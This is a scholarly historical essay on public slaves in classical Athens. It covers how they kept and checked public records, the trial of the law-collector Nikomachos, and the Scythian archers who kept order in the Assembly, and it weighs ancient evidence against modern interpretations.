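The city sold confiscated houses and farms on credit, giving buyers five years to pay for a house and ten for a farm. It also leased out sacred land for ten years. The sellers and the King-archon, the magistrate in charge of many religious matters, used whitened wooden tablets to record the payments due. They brought the tablets to the Council, and a slave, the "public clerk", took charge of them.

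Aristotle explains that on a payment day the slave took down from the pigeon-holes only the tablets listing the sums due that day and gave them to the receivers. The other tablets stayed where they were, so that nobody could erase a debt before it was paid. The receivers sat in the Council chamber and, with the councillors watching, struck off each instalment as the money came in. Aristotle says they then returned the tablets to the slave.

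A man who bought a farm for 3,000 drachmas in ten equal yearly instalments owed 300 drachmas a year. When he paid, the receivers erased that year's entry. If he didn't, they marked the entry and he owed 600 drachmas, because the amount missing was doubled. If he couldn't pay that either, the Council could imprison him. The receivers distributed the money among the magistrates who needed it, and the next day they read out to the Council a tablet showing who had received what. Anyone who suspected wrongdoing could then raise it.

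The procedure made fraud harder by separating possession of the tablets from the right to change them. The slave had access to all the tablets but no authority to erase anything. A dishonest receiver could erase a friend's debt only if it was due that day, and he had to do it in front of the Council. He couldn't erase next year's instalment at the same time, because the slave had left that tablet in its pigeon-hole.

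The system was most vulnerable between payment days. Because the city erased its record of a debt when the debtor paid, an entry that the slave had rubbed out would have looked exactly like one that the receivers had struck off. There may have been another copy of the entries. Aristotle says that the prytany secretary checked all records other than decrees, and these could have included the tablets. The sellers also had some of their transactions carved on stone. But Aristotle does not mention the secretary's check or the stone records in his account of the tablets, and we do not know how often anyone compared the tablets with another record.

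### Eukles and the bronze store

A mid-fourth-century decree (IG II² 120) shows a fuller system of checks. It ordered an inventory of the Chalkotheke, a store on the Acropolis for arms, vessels and other mainly bronze objects. Eukles, a public slave, was to write the list. The prytany secretary, the secretary in charge of decrees and the other secretaries who dealt with public documents were to make their own copies. The secretary of the Council was then to have the list inscribed on a stone in front of the building and to copy out what older stones recorded about the building's contents.

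Catalogues of paper impressions of inscriptions give different dates for this one. The Institute for Advanced Study, in *IG_II(2)_00120*, dates it to 362/1 BC. The Center for Epigraphical and Palaeographical Studies, in *IG II(2) 120 (parts of lines 11ff)* (2014), gives 353/2, as does Ismard.

The decree uses related Greek verbs for the two jobs. Eukles had to list the objects (*apographesthai*, literally "write off"), and the secretaries had to "write against" him (*antigraphesthai*). The second verb can mean copying a document or keeping a record to check it, and an official who did such checking was called an *antigrapheus*.

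If Eukles had recorded 300 shields and the treasurers in charge of the store could produce only 280 a few years later, they could not have claimed that there had never been more. If someone had changed the figure on Eukles' tablet to 280, the secretaries' copies would still have shown 300. Comparison with the tablet would also have revealed if a secretary had altered his copy to protect a friend among the treasurers. To hide the theft of 20 shields, a thief would have had to alter every copy, and before long the stone as well.

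The system worked less well against mistakes in the original count. The secretaries could correct Eukles if they counted the shields with him, but if they only copied his tablet, all the records would have agreed on the wrong number. The older stones were useful here because other people had compiled those lists. A large difference between the old and new figures would have shown that something was missing or that somebody had miscounted.

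Officials could still ask Eukles about the store after the secretaries and treasurers had left office. He appears in another inventory three years later. A Eukles also kept accounts at the sanctuary of Eleusis in the mid-330s. If he was the same man and the later date for the decree is right, he had been doing this kind of work for at least seventeen years.

Other slaves kept similar records. Opsigonos listed the equipment that the city bought and sold for its dockyards between 323 and 321 BC, and served under two different magistrates. At the end of the fourth century, Leon and Zopyrion copied an inventory for the treasurers of Athena. In the third century, a slave called Demetrios listed the offerings in the shrine of the healing god Asklepios. Six years later a younger Demetrios, probably his son, seems to have done the same job, so the skill may sometimes have passed from father to son.

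Ismard points out that accounts often include the slave's name, and suggests that the name worked like a signature and made the record legally valid. No Athenian law contains such a rule. A simpler explanation is that later officials needed to know whom to ask about the record.

### The generals' money and Androtion's crowns

Keeping accounts was harder on campaign, when a general might be spending public money hundreds of miles from any auditor. In his speech *On the Chersonese* (341 BC), Demosthenes advised the Athenians to provide treasurers and public slaves to guard the army's funds as strictly as possible, and to get the account of the money from them and the account of the campaign from the general. This would have made it harder for a general to blame a defeat on lack of pay, or for a treasurer to escape scrutiny because the campaign had succeeded.

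Ismard takes the passage as evidence that public slaves regularly recorded expenses on campaign, under the treasurers' orders. By itself, the passage shows only that Demosthenes thought they should. A later commentator's note on another of his speeches describes this as an Athenian practice, which makes Ismard's view more likely, but the commentator may have relied on passages like this one.

One possible example is Autonomos, secretary to Antimachos, the treasurer of the general Timotheos. When Timotheos was tried in the 370s, the Athenians executed Antimachos and confiscated his property, but Autonomos escaped this punishment. Jacob identified Autonomos as a public slave, and Ismard finds the idea attractive because a difference in status would explain why the two men were treated differently. But the Athenians may have thought that a subordinate was less guilty. Ismard himself notes that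 the name, which means "living under his own laws", is surprising for a slave.

Demosthenes' speech *Against Androtion*, written in about 355 BC for one of Androtion's prosecutors, contains the clearest statement of why a city might trust its slaves more than its politicians. Androtion, a politician and historian, had taken charge of collecting unpaid property tax. He had also persuaded the Athenians to let him melt down gold crowns dedicated to the gods and turn them into bowls. He said the crowns' leaves were falling off with age, and the speaker mocked him for talking as if they were violets or roses instead of gold.

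The legal charge concerned a different proposal of Androtion's, but the speaker used the crowns to make him look like a thief. Androtion had a public slave present to keep a check on the tax money. The speaker thought this was hardly necessary, because every taxpayer knew what he had handed over and could act as his own checking clerk. Nobody could do the same for the crowns, yet Androtion had acted as proposer, goldsmith, treasurer and checking clerk all at once when dealing with them. The speaker said that, by Androtion's own rule for the taxes, the city should trust its slaves rather than him, and implied that he had dropped the rule for the sacred gold so that he could steal it.

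This is weak evidence of theft. The speaker did not say how much gold was missing or show that the bowls weighed less than the crowns. We don't know the verdict, and Androtion's defence does not survive. He might have answered that the Assembly had approved the work and that the treasurers of Athena had weighed the result.

The speech is much better as evidence of what Athenians thought was proper. Its argument would have failed if the jurors had found it odd to use a slave to check a citizen's handling of money. Ismard therefore has good grounds for calling public slaves an instrument for supervising magistrates. Later Athenians followed the practice the speaker had recommended. At the end of the second century BC, the Council chose a public slave called Sopatros, by a show of hands, to work with a commission that was going to melt down some of the offerings on the Acropolis.

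### Attendants in the courts

The Athenians guarded against the bribery of jurors by making sure that nobody knew in advance who would judge which case. Aristotle describes the daily draw for jurors at length, and attendants appear at several stages of it.

Would-be jurors put their tickets into chests, sorted by tribe and by a letter on the ticket. An attendant shook the chests, and a magistrate drew the first tickets. Each man chosen as a juror then drew an acorn, or a token shaped like one, marked with the letter of a court. He showed it to the magistrate, who put his ticket in the box for that court. The juror then showed the acorn or token to an attendant, who gave him a staff in the court's colour. If he tried to enter another court, perhaps because a litigant had paid him to, the colour of his staff would show that he was in the wrong place. The attendants took the boxes of tickets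 to the courts, where the jurors got their tickets back when they collected their pay.

After the vote, attendants emptied the urn of valid ballots onto a board with holes, so that everyone, including the two litigants, could see them. Ismard writes that the slaves counted the votes, but in Aristotle's description, jurors chosen by lot for the task counted them.

Aristotle usually calls these attendants *hypēretai*, a general word for assistants that could also describe free men. He adds the word *dēmosioi* only once, for the attendants who carry the boxes to the courts. Historians infer that the others were also public slaves because they seem to belong to the same staff and nothing in the passage suggests otherwise. The status of the man with the staffs is therefore less certain than that of the slave in the Metroon.

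The attendants had hardly any room for judgment in these tasks. Shaking a chest takes no expertise, and a man who did it in front of hundreds of suspicious citizens could not easily cheat. Their control of the door may have given them more freedom. Plutarch, writing more than four hundred years later, says that the young Demosthenes wanted to hear a famous speaker in a trial. The slave who looked after him knew the public slaves who opened the courts, and they found the boy a seat where he could listen without being seen. The story may be an invention, but Plutarch evidently expected his readers to believe that doorkeepers did favours.

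### The secretary and the slave

Citizen secretaries did some of the city's paperwork themselves. Ismard's general argument is that Athens gave administrative expertise to slaves in order to keep it out of politics. Faraguna objects that every known secretary of the fifth century was a citizen. This is a serious objection to any claim that citizens left writing to slaves. It weakens the narrower point that only the slaves stayed in their posts less, because the secretaries changed at least once a year.

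The slaves and the citizen secretaries had different public duties. When the Assembly ordered an inscription, it gave the job to the secretary. A typical decree of the mid-fourth century (*IG II3 1 509*, translated at Attic Inscriptions) instructs the prytany secretary to inscribe the text on a stone and set it up on the Acropolis, with twenty drachmas from the People's fund to pay for it. A slave might find the document and copy it, but the secretary was responsible for getting the stone set up. Another citizen secretary, elected by the Athenians, read documents aloud to the Council and Assembly. Aristotle says this was his only duty.

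A secretary could also win praise for his work. A decree of 335/4 BC, translated by Attic Inscriptions in *Honours for Phyleus of Oinoe*, honours a man who had been elected secretary to the Council and People the year before. It records that he had performed his office well and according to the laws, and that all the prytanies had awarded him crowns. Slaves received some recognition too. Those who served the Council first appear alongside its standing committee in an honorary decree of 343/2, and do so regularly from 303/2. In 302/1 the Athenians passed a decree honouring an individual public slave.

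These slaves decided how to look for a document and could probably make a magistrate wait for it, but they could not decide what a law should say, whether a man owed money or who had won a lawsuit. Plato took clerks with long experience of public business seriously enough to consider them as rivals of the true statesman, though he rejected them. The slaves' main opportunity for abuse came when they were alone with the documents.

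Athenians knew that records could be altered. In the 390s a man named Mantitheos had to explain why his name was on an old wooden tablet listing the cavalry who had served under the Thirty, the oligarchs of 404/3. He told the Council that the list was unreliable and that someone could have tampered with it. He did not accuse a slave, and Ismard gives no example of a public slave in classical Athens falsifying a record.

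He does give one from Tlos, a city in Lycia, now in south-western Turkey. In the middle of the first century AD, the Roman governor found additions and deletions in documents that a public slave called Tryphon was responsible for. He had Tryphon whipped and announced that the punishment should be a lesson to other public slaves. But this was four centuries after Eukles and under Roman rule, so we cannot infer from it how the Athenians would have dealt with a dishonest archivist.

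## Nikomachos and the citizens who were experts

Nikomachos, an Athenian citizen, was also accused of tampering with public records, and he stood trial in 399 BC. He had spent about ten years collecting and writing up the laws, and his accuser said that his father had been a public slave. Whether or not this was true, Nikomachos was a free man who held public office because he had a clerk's skills. His career is therefore hard to reconcile with any account in which Athens left expert work to slaves.

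### Writing up the laws

In 410 BC the Athenians set up a board called the *anagrapheis*, the "writers-up" of the laws. It worked until 404, when the Thirty overthrew the democracy, and again from 403 to 399. Nikomachos is the only member whose name survives, and we do not know how many colleagues he had.

A decree of 409/8 shows one of the board's tasks. The Assembly told the writers-up to get Draco's old law on homicide from the King-archon. They and the secretary of the Council were to inscribe it on a stone in front of the Royal Stoa, a public building in the Agora. The sellers were to arrange the contract with the mason, and a board of treasurers was to pay him.

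Many historians have regarded the writers-up as copyists, while others have credited them with wide discretion over the law. Miśkiewicz (2025), in *Anagrapheis ton nomon and the 'Evolving Law Reform'*, takes a position between them. He argues that the writers-up did their hardest work before any inscribing, when they had to find the laws, identify the correct texts and prepare them for the Assembly's final approval. This work required judgment but did not give the board the power to make law.

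### The charges

One of the prosecution speeches survives, Lysias' *Against Nicomachus* (translated in 1930). Lysias wrote speeches for other people to deliver, and we do not know who delivered this one. The speaker made four main accusations.

He said first that Nikomachos had overstayed both his terms. The Athenians had given him four months to write up the laws of Solon, the early sixth-century lawgiver, but he had taken six years. After 403 he had taken four years over a job that needed thirty days.

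Secondly, he had escaped the audit and had presented no accounts for four years.

The third accusation was that he took money to insert some laws and erase others. According to the speaker, this went on until opponents in the same lawsuit were producing contradictory laws that both had got from him. When magistrates fined him and took him to court, he refused to hand the laws over.

The last accusation was that Nikomachos, while working on the calendar of public sacrifices in his second term, had listed more sacrifices than the city had authorised, at an extra cost of six talents a year. As a result, the year before, the city had been unable to afford some ancestral sacrifices costing three talents. The speaker calculated that without the additions the city could have paid for these and had three talents left over. In two years the additions had cost twelve talents, or 72,000 drachmas, when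 the Spartans were demanding repayment of a debt and the city's walls and ship sheds were falling down.

### How much to believe

The dates of the two terms are probably right, since the jurors would have remembered them. But the speaker was wrong to suggest that Nikomachos had simply refused to leave. When the Assembly gave the writers-up another job in 409/8, inscribing Draco's law, their original four months had almost certainly run out, so the Assembly knew that the board was still working. The restored democracy appointed Nikomachos again in 403, which it probably would not have done if he had spent six years defying the city.

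The complaint about the audit is also doubtful. In the translation that Miśkiewicz uses, the speaker says that Athens suffered disaster "before he gave up his office and agreed to submit accounts", which implies that Nikomachos did eventually submit them. The speech's manuscript title describes it as a prosecution at an audit. Such titles are not always reliable, and some historians think the case came to court by another route. But if the title is correct, the accuser was complaining that Nikomachos had avoided an audit while Nikomachos was undergoing one. Nikomachos may well have gone four years without the usual checks. Miśkiewicz suggests that the Athenians had made special rules for an unusual office, which would make the delay legal.

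The speaker had very little evidence that Nikomachos had sold laws. He did not identify a law that Nikomachos had inserted for money or anyone who had paid him, and he had no laws read out in court. Contradictory laws could have reached the courts without bribery, because a man who collects two centuries of legislation will find texts that disagree. He also has to include some texts and leave others out, which an enemy can call inserting and erasing laws.

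The most specific story about a law concerns the politician Cleophon, who accused the Council of conspiring against the democracy in 405, after Athens had lost its fleet. His enemies had him arrested, but they were afraid that an ordinary jury would not sentence him to death. Lysias' speaker says that on the day of the trial Nikomachos produced a law requiring the Council to judge the case with the jurors, and Cleophon was condemned. The speaker does not quite say that the law was a forgery. Miśkiewicz thinks that Nikomachos was only doing his job, which included producing laws when the city needed them. This is possible, but the timing was very convenient for Cleophon's enemies. Few people could have checked on the spot whether the law was genuine or still in force, so they had to trust Nikomachos, who had been collecting the laws.

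The prosecutor used this story to portray Nikomachos as an enemy of the democracy, but he admitted that Nikomachos had gone into exile under the Thirty. He also had to deny having been one of the Four Hundred, the oligarchs who seized power in 411. Most historians therefore think that the prosecutor was the one with oligarchic connections. In the abstract *The Case against Nikomachos and the Amnesty (Lys. 30.7-14)*, Carawan warns that the usual reading of this part of the speech depends on changes that editors made to the Greek text in the eighteenth century.

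The charge about the sacrifices has the best support. The speaker called witnesses and gave figures, and Nikomachos apparently did not deny that his list was long. According to the speaker, Nikomachos told people that he had written it out of piety and that the Athenians could erase it if they disapproved. The extra money had paid for sacrifices, and the speaker did not show that any of it had reached Nikomachos. Carawan (2010), in *The Case against Nikomachos*, accepts that excessive additions were the real issue. He suggests that the prosecutor wanted to cancel religious obligations introduced between 403 and 401, when Athens and Eleusis were separate states.

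Whether Nikomachos exceeded his instructions depends partly on which documents he was supposed to copy. In the usual text of the speech, the authorised sacrifices were those on the old tablets and on certain inscribed stones. *Rites and Wrongs* (Davis 2024) follows a newer reading of a garbled phrase, which leaves only the tablets. A calendar based on both would presumably have been longer than one based on the tablets alone, so an honest disagreement about sources could account for much of the extra expense.

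No source records the verdict. Davis thinks Nikomachos was probably acquitted, though the Athenians may have shortened his calendar afterwards. Carawan connects a large erasure on the surviving stones of the calendar with the cancellation the prosecutor wanted. But the Athenians could have decided to spend less on sacrifices without convicting the man who had listed them.

### "Yourself its slave"

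Near the start of the speech, the speaker said it would take too long to explain how Nikomachos' father had been a public slave, but he returned to the subject repeatedly. He accused Nikomachos of treating the city's property as his own when he was himself "its slave" (*dēmosios*). He added that if Nikomachos deserved death for his own crimes, he deserved to be sold for his ancestry.

*Servile Invective in Classical Athens* (Kamen 2009) collects many similar insults. Lysias' speaker said that Nikomachos had gone from slave to citizen and from beggar to rich man. About seventy years later, Demosthenes said almost the same of Aeschines, whom everyone knew to be a citizen. The orator Andocides claimed that the father of Hyperbolos, another politician, was a branded slave still working in the public mint. That would have made Hyperbolos the son of a public slave too, but he was of citizen birth.

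Kamen nevertheless thinks that Nikomachos did have slaves in his family. In her view, speakers first used this kind of abuse against freed slaves and their children, whose rise made citizens uneasy, and later extended it to people with no connection to slavery. This may explain where the insult came from, but it cannot show whether Nikomachos had such a connection. In Lysias's speech against a man called Agoratos, the speaker names the defendant's father and the father's two owners. The speaker against Nikomachos does not name the father or say what work he did, and calls witnesses only about the sacrifices.

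The claim could still be true. In *Nicomachus and the Servants of the City*, Azoulay, Ismard and colleagues (2025) suggest that a public slave may have taught his son the skills of a clerk, and that the son's service to Athens may have helped him become a citizen. This would explain how Nikomachos learned his trade. But their only evidence that this happened to Nikomachos is an insult, and a free man could also have learned the trade by working as a clerk.

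The obvious defence of Nikomachos was that he knew the laws better than anyone else. By using the insult to connect this knowledge with slavery, the speaker could make it a reason to distrust him. He reminded the jurors that their ancestors had chosen Solon, Themistocles and Pericles as lawgivers, believing that laws would match the character of the men who made them, while the present generation had chosen Nikomachos, a certain Teisamenos and other former under-secretaries. On this view, years of office work suggested that a man lacked the good character a lawgiver needed.

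Some Athenians shared the speaker's dislike of such men. In *Frogs*, a comedy of 405 BC, Aristophanes complained that the city was full of under-secretaries who deceived the people. Later in the play, the god of the underworld calls on Cleophon and a man named Nikomachos, probably the one in the speech, to hurry up and die.

But the speaker also had to admit that the people trusted these men. Miśkiewicz argues that the Athenians had elected Nikomachos, rather than choosing him by lot, because he had relevant experience. The Greek verb can simply mean "choose", but it would have been odd to blame the voters for a choice made by lot.

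### The rule about under-secretaries

The speaker contrasted Nikomachos' long tenure with a rule that nobody could serve the same magistracy twice as under-secretary (*hypogrammateus*), an assistant who did paperwork for a magistrate or a board. A man who had worked for the receivers, for example, could not work for them again, though the rule did not stop him from moving to the sellers. He could therefore make a career of such work, as Nikomachos may have done, but only by changing offices.

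The speaker does not explain the purpose of the rule. The most likely reason is that an assistant who stayed could have hidden mistakes from each new set of magistrates or sold favours without their knowledge. This passage is the only evidence for the rule, but the speaker would have gained little by inventing it, since many jurors had held office and would have known it was false.

This is the best support in the speech for Ismard's general argument about keeping expertise out of politics. The city limited how long free assistants could keep a post, but we know of no comparable rule for public slaves such as Eukles. Yet the Athenians would make an exception for a citizen when the job required it. They let Nikomachos keep his post for years because nobody could learn the laws of Athens in a single term.

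### Pericles, Eubulus and Lycurgus

Other citizens used expert knowledge at a much higher level. Ismard writes that the modern expert, whose knowledge gives him a claim to govern, was unknown to the Athenian democracy. Hunt objects that Pericles came close to being one. In Thucydides' history of the war with Sparta, Pericles bases his arguments on how much money Athens has and how many men it can field, the kind of knowledge Ismard tends to reserve for public slaves. The clerks may have compiled some of the figures, but Pericles understood what they meant for the war and could use them to persuade the Assembly.

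Demont adds that the voters re-elected Pericles as general fourteen times in a row, which gave him far more experience than any magistrate chosen by lot. Demont also mentions Eubulus and Lycurgus, who had great influence over Athenian finance in the middle and later fourth century, and points out that Ismard himself discusses them. In his view, Nikomachos was another citizen expert, whose status was uncertain only in his enemies' speeches.

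Demont's wider objection is to Ismard's use of the word "expert". Athens was governed largely by men who could persuade the Assembly, which required knowledge as well as a good speaking style. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists the subjects a political speaker had to know: public finance, war and peace, the defence of the country, imports and exports, and legislation. Demont observes that Ismard's book leaves out this kind of expertise, because no slave could address the Assembly. A historian who looks for experts only among people barred from politics will naturally find that experts had no political power.

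Ismard could reply that he means a right to govern, which these men did not have. According to Hunt, Ismard claims that democratic ideology did not accept any special expertise as a legitimate route to elected office. Knowledge of finance alone could not make Pericles a general. He had to win an election every year, and the Assembly could reject his advice however good his figures were. Ismard could say the same of Eubulus and Lycurgus, whose knowledge made them persuasive but gave them no right to be obeyed.

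This reply works fairly well for Pericles but less well for Nikomachos, who was no great orator or general as far as we know. If Miśkiewicz is right about the election, the voters gave Nikomachos an office because he had the skills for it. Ismard and his colleagues now place him in a group of free men and slaves who served the city outside politics. They can cite Plato, who argued that clerks are not statesmen because they serve and do not rule. But Plato was describing what a statesman ought to be, and the prosecutor complained that Nikomachos had become far more than a servant.

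Ismard's claim holds in a narrower form despite these objections. Athens did not give anyone power simply for being an expert, and it kept its expert slaves out of politics altogether. Citizens with expert knowledge could take part, and voters sometimes preferred them. Eukles may have known the contents of the bronze store better than any politician in Athens, but he could not have argued in the Assembly about how to use the shields.

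## The Scythian archers

In the fifth century BC the Scythian archers, who were public slaves, kept order in the Assembly. If a man refused to leave the speakers' platform, the councillors presiding over the meeting could order the archers to drag him off. The archers had more direct physical power over citizens than any clerk or coin tester. Much of what we know about them comes from the comedies of Aristophanes.

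### The archers at work

In the opening scene of *Acharnians* (425 BC), a farmer called Dikaiopolis waits for the Assembly to begin. When it does, a man who claims to be immortal says that the gods have authorised him to make peace with Sparta, and complains that the presiding councillors will not pay his travel expenses. The herald calls for the archers. Dikaiopolis ignores them and protests to the councillors that it is wrong to arrest a man who wanted to make peace.

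The archers did similar work in the Council. In *Knights* (424 BC), a sausage-seller competes with a caricature of the politician Cleon. He distracts the councillors from his rival's speech by announcing that small fish are the cheapest they have been since the war began. When the rival tries to keep talking, the presiding councillors and the archers drag him away (line 665). In *Assemblywomen*, from the late 390s, a woman says that the archers carry drunks out of the Assembly, and the heroine plans to use her elbows if the archers grab her.

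The archers could also make arrests elsewhere in the city. In *Lysistrata* (411 BC), the women of Athens have occupied the Acropolis, and a magistrate, one of ten special commissioners the city appointed after a disastrous expedition to Sicily, arrives to fetch money for the fleet. He orders an archer to seize Lysistrata and tie her hands (line 433). She replies that if the archer touches her he will be sorry, public slave (*dēmosios*) or not. The magistrate sends in more archers one at a time, and old women frighten them off. He then orders all of them to charge in formation, but the market women rout them. When he laments his archers' defeat (line 462), Lysistrata asks whether he thought he was fighting slaves.

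In *Women at the Thesmophoria*, from the same year, an archer guards a man who has disguised himself as a woman to get into a festival closed to men. A presiding councillor arrives with the archer and tells him to tie the intruder to a plank, guard him and whip anyone who comes near. When the prisoner asks to take off his dress, the councillor replies that the Council has decided he must wear it. The archer sticks to his orders through several rescue attempts, until the poet Euripides, the prisoner's relative, distracts him with a dancing girl.

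In a surviving fragment by Eupolis, another comic poet, someone wants one of the archers to fetch a woman and auction her for whatever she will bring. Olson's *Ταξίαρχοι (fr. 273)*, a commentary on the fragment, doubts an old suggestion that the speaker is the general Phormio, because nothing else indicates that generals commanded these archers. Elsewhere they almost always take orders from the presiding councillors, though in *Lysistrata* they take them from a commissioner whose office existed only because of the emergency.

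### What the comedies can prove

Aristophanes' jokes about the archers depended on his audience knowing their usual duties. When Lysistrata holds a meeting of women early in the play, she calls for her female Scythian and tells her to put down her shield. This would have puzzled spectators who did not expect a Scythian on duty at a public meeting. The comedies are therefore good evidence that the archers attended such meetings, took orders from a magistrate and removed people by force.

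Plato's *Protagoras*, which is not a comedy, supports this. In it, Socrates says that if someone who knows nothing about shipbuilding tries to advise the Assembly on it, the citizens laugh and shout until he gives up or the archers drag him off on the presiding councillors' orders. Xenophon tells a similar story about Plato's brother Glaucon, who tried to address the people before he was twenty and was dragged from the platform, but does not say who dragged him.

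The comedies are much poorer evidence of what the archers were like as people. In *Scythians*, Harland lists the stereotypes: the archers speak with strong accents, lust after women and soil themselves in fear. Comic heroes usually get the better of anyone in authority, so the archers had to lose their fights. The presiding councillors would probably not have kept using the archers for decades if real ones had run away from bread-sellers. But their bad Greek may have had some basis in fact, since many had probably arrived as adults.

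Comedy also cannot show how often something happened, so we do not know whether the archers removed a speaker at every meeting or once a year. In *Acharnians*, a red-dyed rope is used to herd idlers from the Agora to the Assembly and mark their clothes, but Aristophanes does not say who held it. In *Ni ciudadanos, ni siquiera helenos*, a study of the archers, Sánchez Sanz (2023) assumes that they did, which is likely but still a guess.

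### Policing without police

The archers did little of what a modern police force does, although historians often call them police. No ancient source shows them investigating a crime or looking for a suspect on their own initiative. Athens had no detectives or public prosecutor. As Harris reports in *Who Enforced the Law in Classical Athens?*, Virginia Hunter concluded in *Policing Athens* (1994) that citizens did most of the policing themselves, from looking into a crime to bringing the case to court.

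Demosthenes' speech *Against Androtion* explains the choices open to a victim of theft. If he was strong and confident, he could arrest the thief himself and take him to the magistrates, though he risked a fine of 1,000 drachmas if his case failed badly. If he was too weak, he could lead the magistrates to the thief and let them make the arrest. If he was afraid even of that, he could bring a written charge, and a poor man who could not risk the fine could bring a private suit. In each case the victim had to begin the process, and usually had to argue the case in court as well. Relatives normally prosecuted a murderer, and any willing citizen could prosecute many offences against the city. Magistrates had a real part in enforcing the law, but they often waited for a citizen to bring them a case.

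The Athenians could organise a larger inquiry when they were frightened enough. In 415 BC, shortly before the expedition to Sicily, someone damaged the statues of Hermes throughout Athens. The city appointed citizens, rather than the archers, to investigate and offered rewards of up to 10,000 drachmas for information. It relied on informers, including slaves who testified against their masters.

The evidence is weak for several other duties that modern accounts give the archers. Many historians assume that they helped the Eleven, the board in charge of the prison, to make arrests. The Eleven certainly had public slaves with them, but Olson finds no specific evidence that these slaves were archers. The only evidence that the archers had duties in the lawcourts is a statement by Pollux, who compiled a Greek dictionary in the second century AD. Sánchez Sanz thinks they kept order at festivals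 and processions, but admits there is no direct testimony for this.

### Two kinds of archer

Athens also had a corps of archers who fought in its wars, and writers often called both groups *toxotai*, "archers". Pritchard (2018), in *The Archers of Classical Athens*, argues that the Athenians created this corps in 483/2 BC, when they were building a much larger fleet. Warships usually carried four archers, who shot at enemy rowers and helped to repel boarders. In 431 the corps had 1,600 men. They were free and included citizens and resident foreigners, some of whom were not Greek.

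It is unclear whether a decree that probably dates from the 440s refers to the slave archers or to citizens from the military corps. It ordered the building of a guardhouse at the entrance to the Acropolis to keep out robbers and runaway slaves. The guards were to be three archers "from the tribe serving as the executive committee", in Pritchard's translation. Only citizens belonged to tribes, so several scholars have concluded that the guards were citizens. Pritchard replies that the phrase could refer to the presiding councillors as a committee, and that the decree told them to post three of their Scythian archers at the gate. If he is right, this is the only contemporary inscription that shows the slave archers at work. But his reading requires "from the tribe" to mean "from the slaves under the tribe's command", and the more literal reading makes good sense.

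A story in Thucydides raises the same problem. When an oligarchic government fell in 411, one of its generals, Aristarchus, fled to a frontier fort with some of "the most barbarian" archers and helped the enemy capture the fort. Some historians have identified these archers as the Scythian slaves. Pritchard thinks they belonged to the military corps, and he is probably right, since Aristarchus was a general and no other evidence suggests that generals commanded the slaves.

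### How many, and when

Andocides, speaking in the late 390s, says that the city bought three hundred Scythian archers during an early peace with Sparta. About fifty years later, Aeschines gave the same number in a very similar passage. Aeschines was almost certainly following Andocides, so the two speeches count as one source for the figure. Sánchez Sanz suggests that Andocides drew on Aeschines, but the dates make this impossible. Andocides is not a very careful source. Pritchard accepts an earlier scholar's verdict that the history in his speech contains remarkable errors. For example, the speech implies that Athens had no archers of its own until long after 480, when Athenian archers fought the Persians at Salamis.

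The higher figure, a thousand archers, comes from a late marginal note on *Acharnians* and from a Byzantine dictionary. According to the note, as translated in TheCollector's magazine article *The Scythian Archers of Ancient Athens*, the archers were public slaves who first lived in tents in the middle of the Agora and later moved to the Areopagus, a nearby hill.

Sánchez Sanz defends the figure of a thousand archers by comparing Athens with modern cities. With about 250,000 inhabitants, Athens would have had one archer for every 250 people. The Madrid region has one police officer for every 254, and the province of Buenos Aires one for every 194. But modern police also investigate crimes, direct traffic and patrol at night, and there is no sign that the archers did any of this. The comparison shows that Athens could have housed a thousand archers without seeming overrun by them, but it doesn't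 explain why the city needed so many.

The cost is a stronger objection. If the city spent half a drachma a day on each archer, three hundred would have cost nine talents a year and a thousand would have cost thirty. Nikomachos' accuser thought an extra six talents a year for sacrifices was a scandal, although he was speaking after Athens had lost the war and its empire.

Pritchard thinks that later writers confused the slaves with the military archers. This would explain why the figure is too high, but not why it is exactly a thousand, since the sources give 1,200 or 1,600 military archers. Perhaps the writer of the note used a round number. Three hundred is the safer figure because it is older and fits the archers' known duties better. If the force never grew much beyond 300, more of the public slaves in Ismard's estimate had other jobs.

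The date of the purchase is uncertain because Andocides' account of the peace does not fit any real treaty well. Harland puts it in the 470s, Olson and Pritchard prefer the middle of the century, and Ismard allows any date between 479 and 449. Demir, in *A Newly Proposed Dating for the Recruitment by Athens of Scythian Archers*, argues from the state of Athenian politics that the need for the archers arose just after 457. Thucydides reports that around that time some Athenians hoped a Spartan army would end the democracy. This would have given the democrats a motive to acquire guards, but they may have had other reasons to want them earlier or later.

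Sánchez Sanz also considers the peace of 421, because Andocides mentions the building of a hundred warships in the same passage. That date is too late, since archers were already removing speakers in Aristophanes' comedies of 425 and 424. Sánchez Sanz also suggests that the three hundred could have been soldiers hired for the ships, but this is hard to reconcile with Andocides' statement that the city bought them. However, Andocides' passage lists military resources and does not mention keeping order in the Assembly. Historians connect his three hundred with Aristophanes' archers because both groups were Scythian and owned by the city.

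### Speusinios, Scythia and the bow

Late writers also call these slaves *speusinioi*, after a founder. Pollux calls him Speusis, he is Peusis in the note on *Acharnians*, and modern historians often write Speusinios or Speusinos. The note describes him only as one of the politicians of old, and no classical author mentions him. Agreement among the late sources proves little, because their compilers copied from one another and from the same lost books. *Speusinioi* resembles the Greek verb *speudein*, "to hurry", so it may have begun as a nickname, and a scholar who did not understand it could have invented a founder to explain it. The founder may equally have been a real politician who proposed the purchase.

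The archers may not all have come from Scythia, the steppe country north of the Black Sea. Greek colonies on that coast bought captives from the Scythians and sold them on, so Athens could have bought men there. Ismard thinks some of the archers may have been Thracians or Getae, peoples who lived further south and west. Sánchez Sanz believes they were Scythians, since Greeks had long experience of Scythian archers in their armies. But Athens had to replace archers who died, and over sixty or seventy years it probably could not always find Scythians. If the archers all wore the same pointed cap, trousers and sleeved jacket, few citizens would have asked where each one was born.

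Athenians knew Scythian dress before the city owned any archers. Harland includes pictures of Athenian pots from between about 550 and 500 BC that show figures in this dress, some of them in battle. Most of the pots are decades too early to date the purchase of the archers or to show slaves keeping order. They suggest, however, that Athenians already associated the dress with fighting men from a distant and violent country when they bought the archers.

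*Women at the Thesmophoria* provides the best evidence that the archers carried bows inside the city. The guard cannot pay the drachma that Euripides asks for the dancing girl, so he leaves his bow-case as a deposit. He also has the whip that the councillor told him to use, and he threatens to cut off Euripides' head with a sword when Euripides tries to free the prisoner. Ismard accepts that the archers carried whips, thinks they very likely carried bows and is less sure about daggers. No scene shows an archer shooting at anyone, and a bow would have been of little use for removing one man from a crowd of several thousand. The bow was probably mainly part of the uniform, although it could have been useful against a fugitive in the open.

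### How the archers disappeared

The last certain reference to the archers on duty is in *Assemblywomen*. Most historians think the city had disbanded them by the early 370s. They often date this to 378/7, because the conveners of the People appear then and seem to have taken over keeping order in the Assembly. These citizen officials also supervised the coin tester in the Agora.

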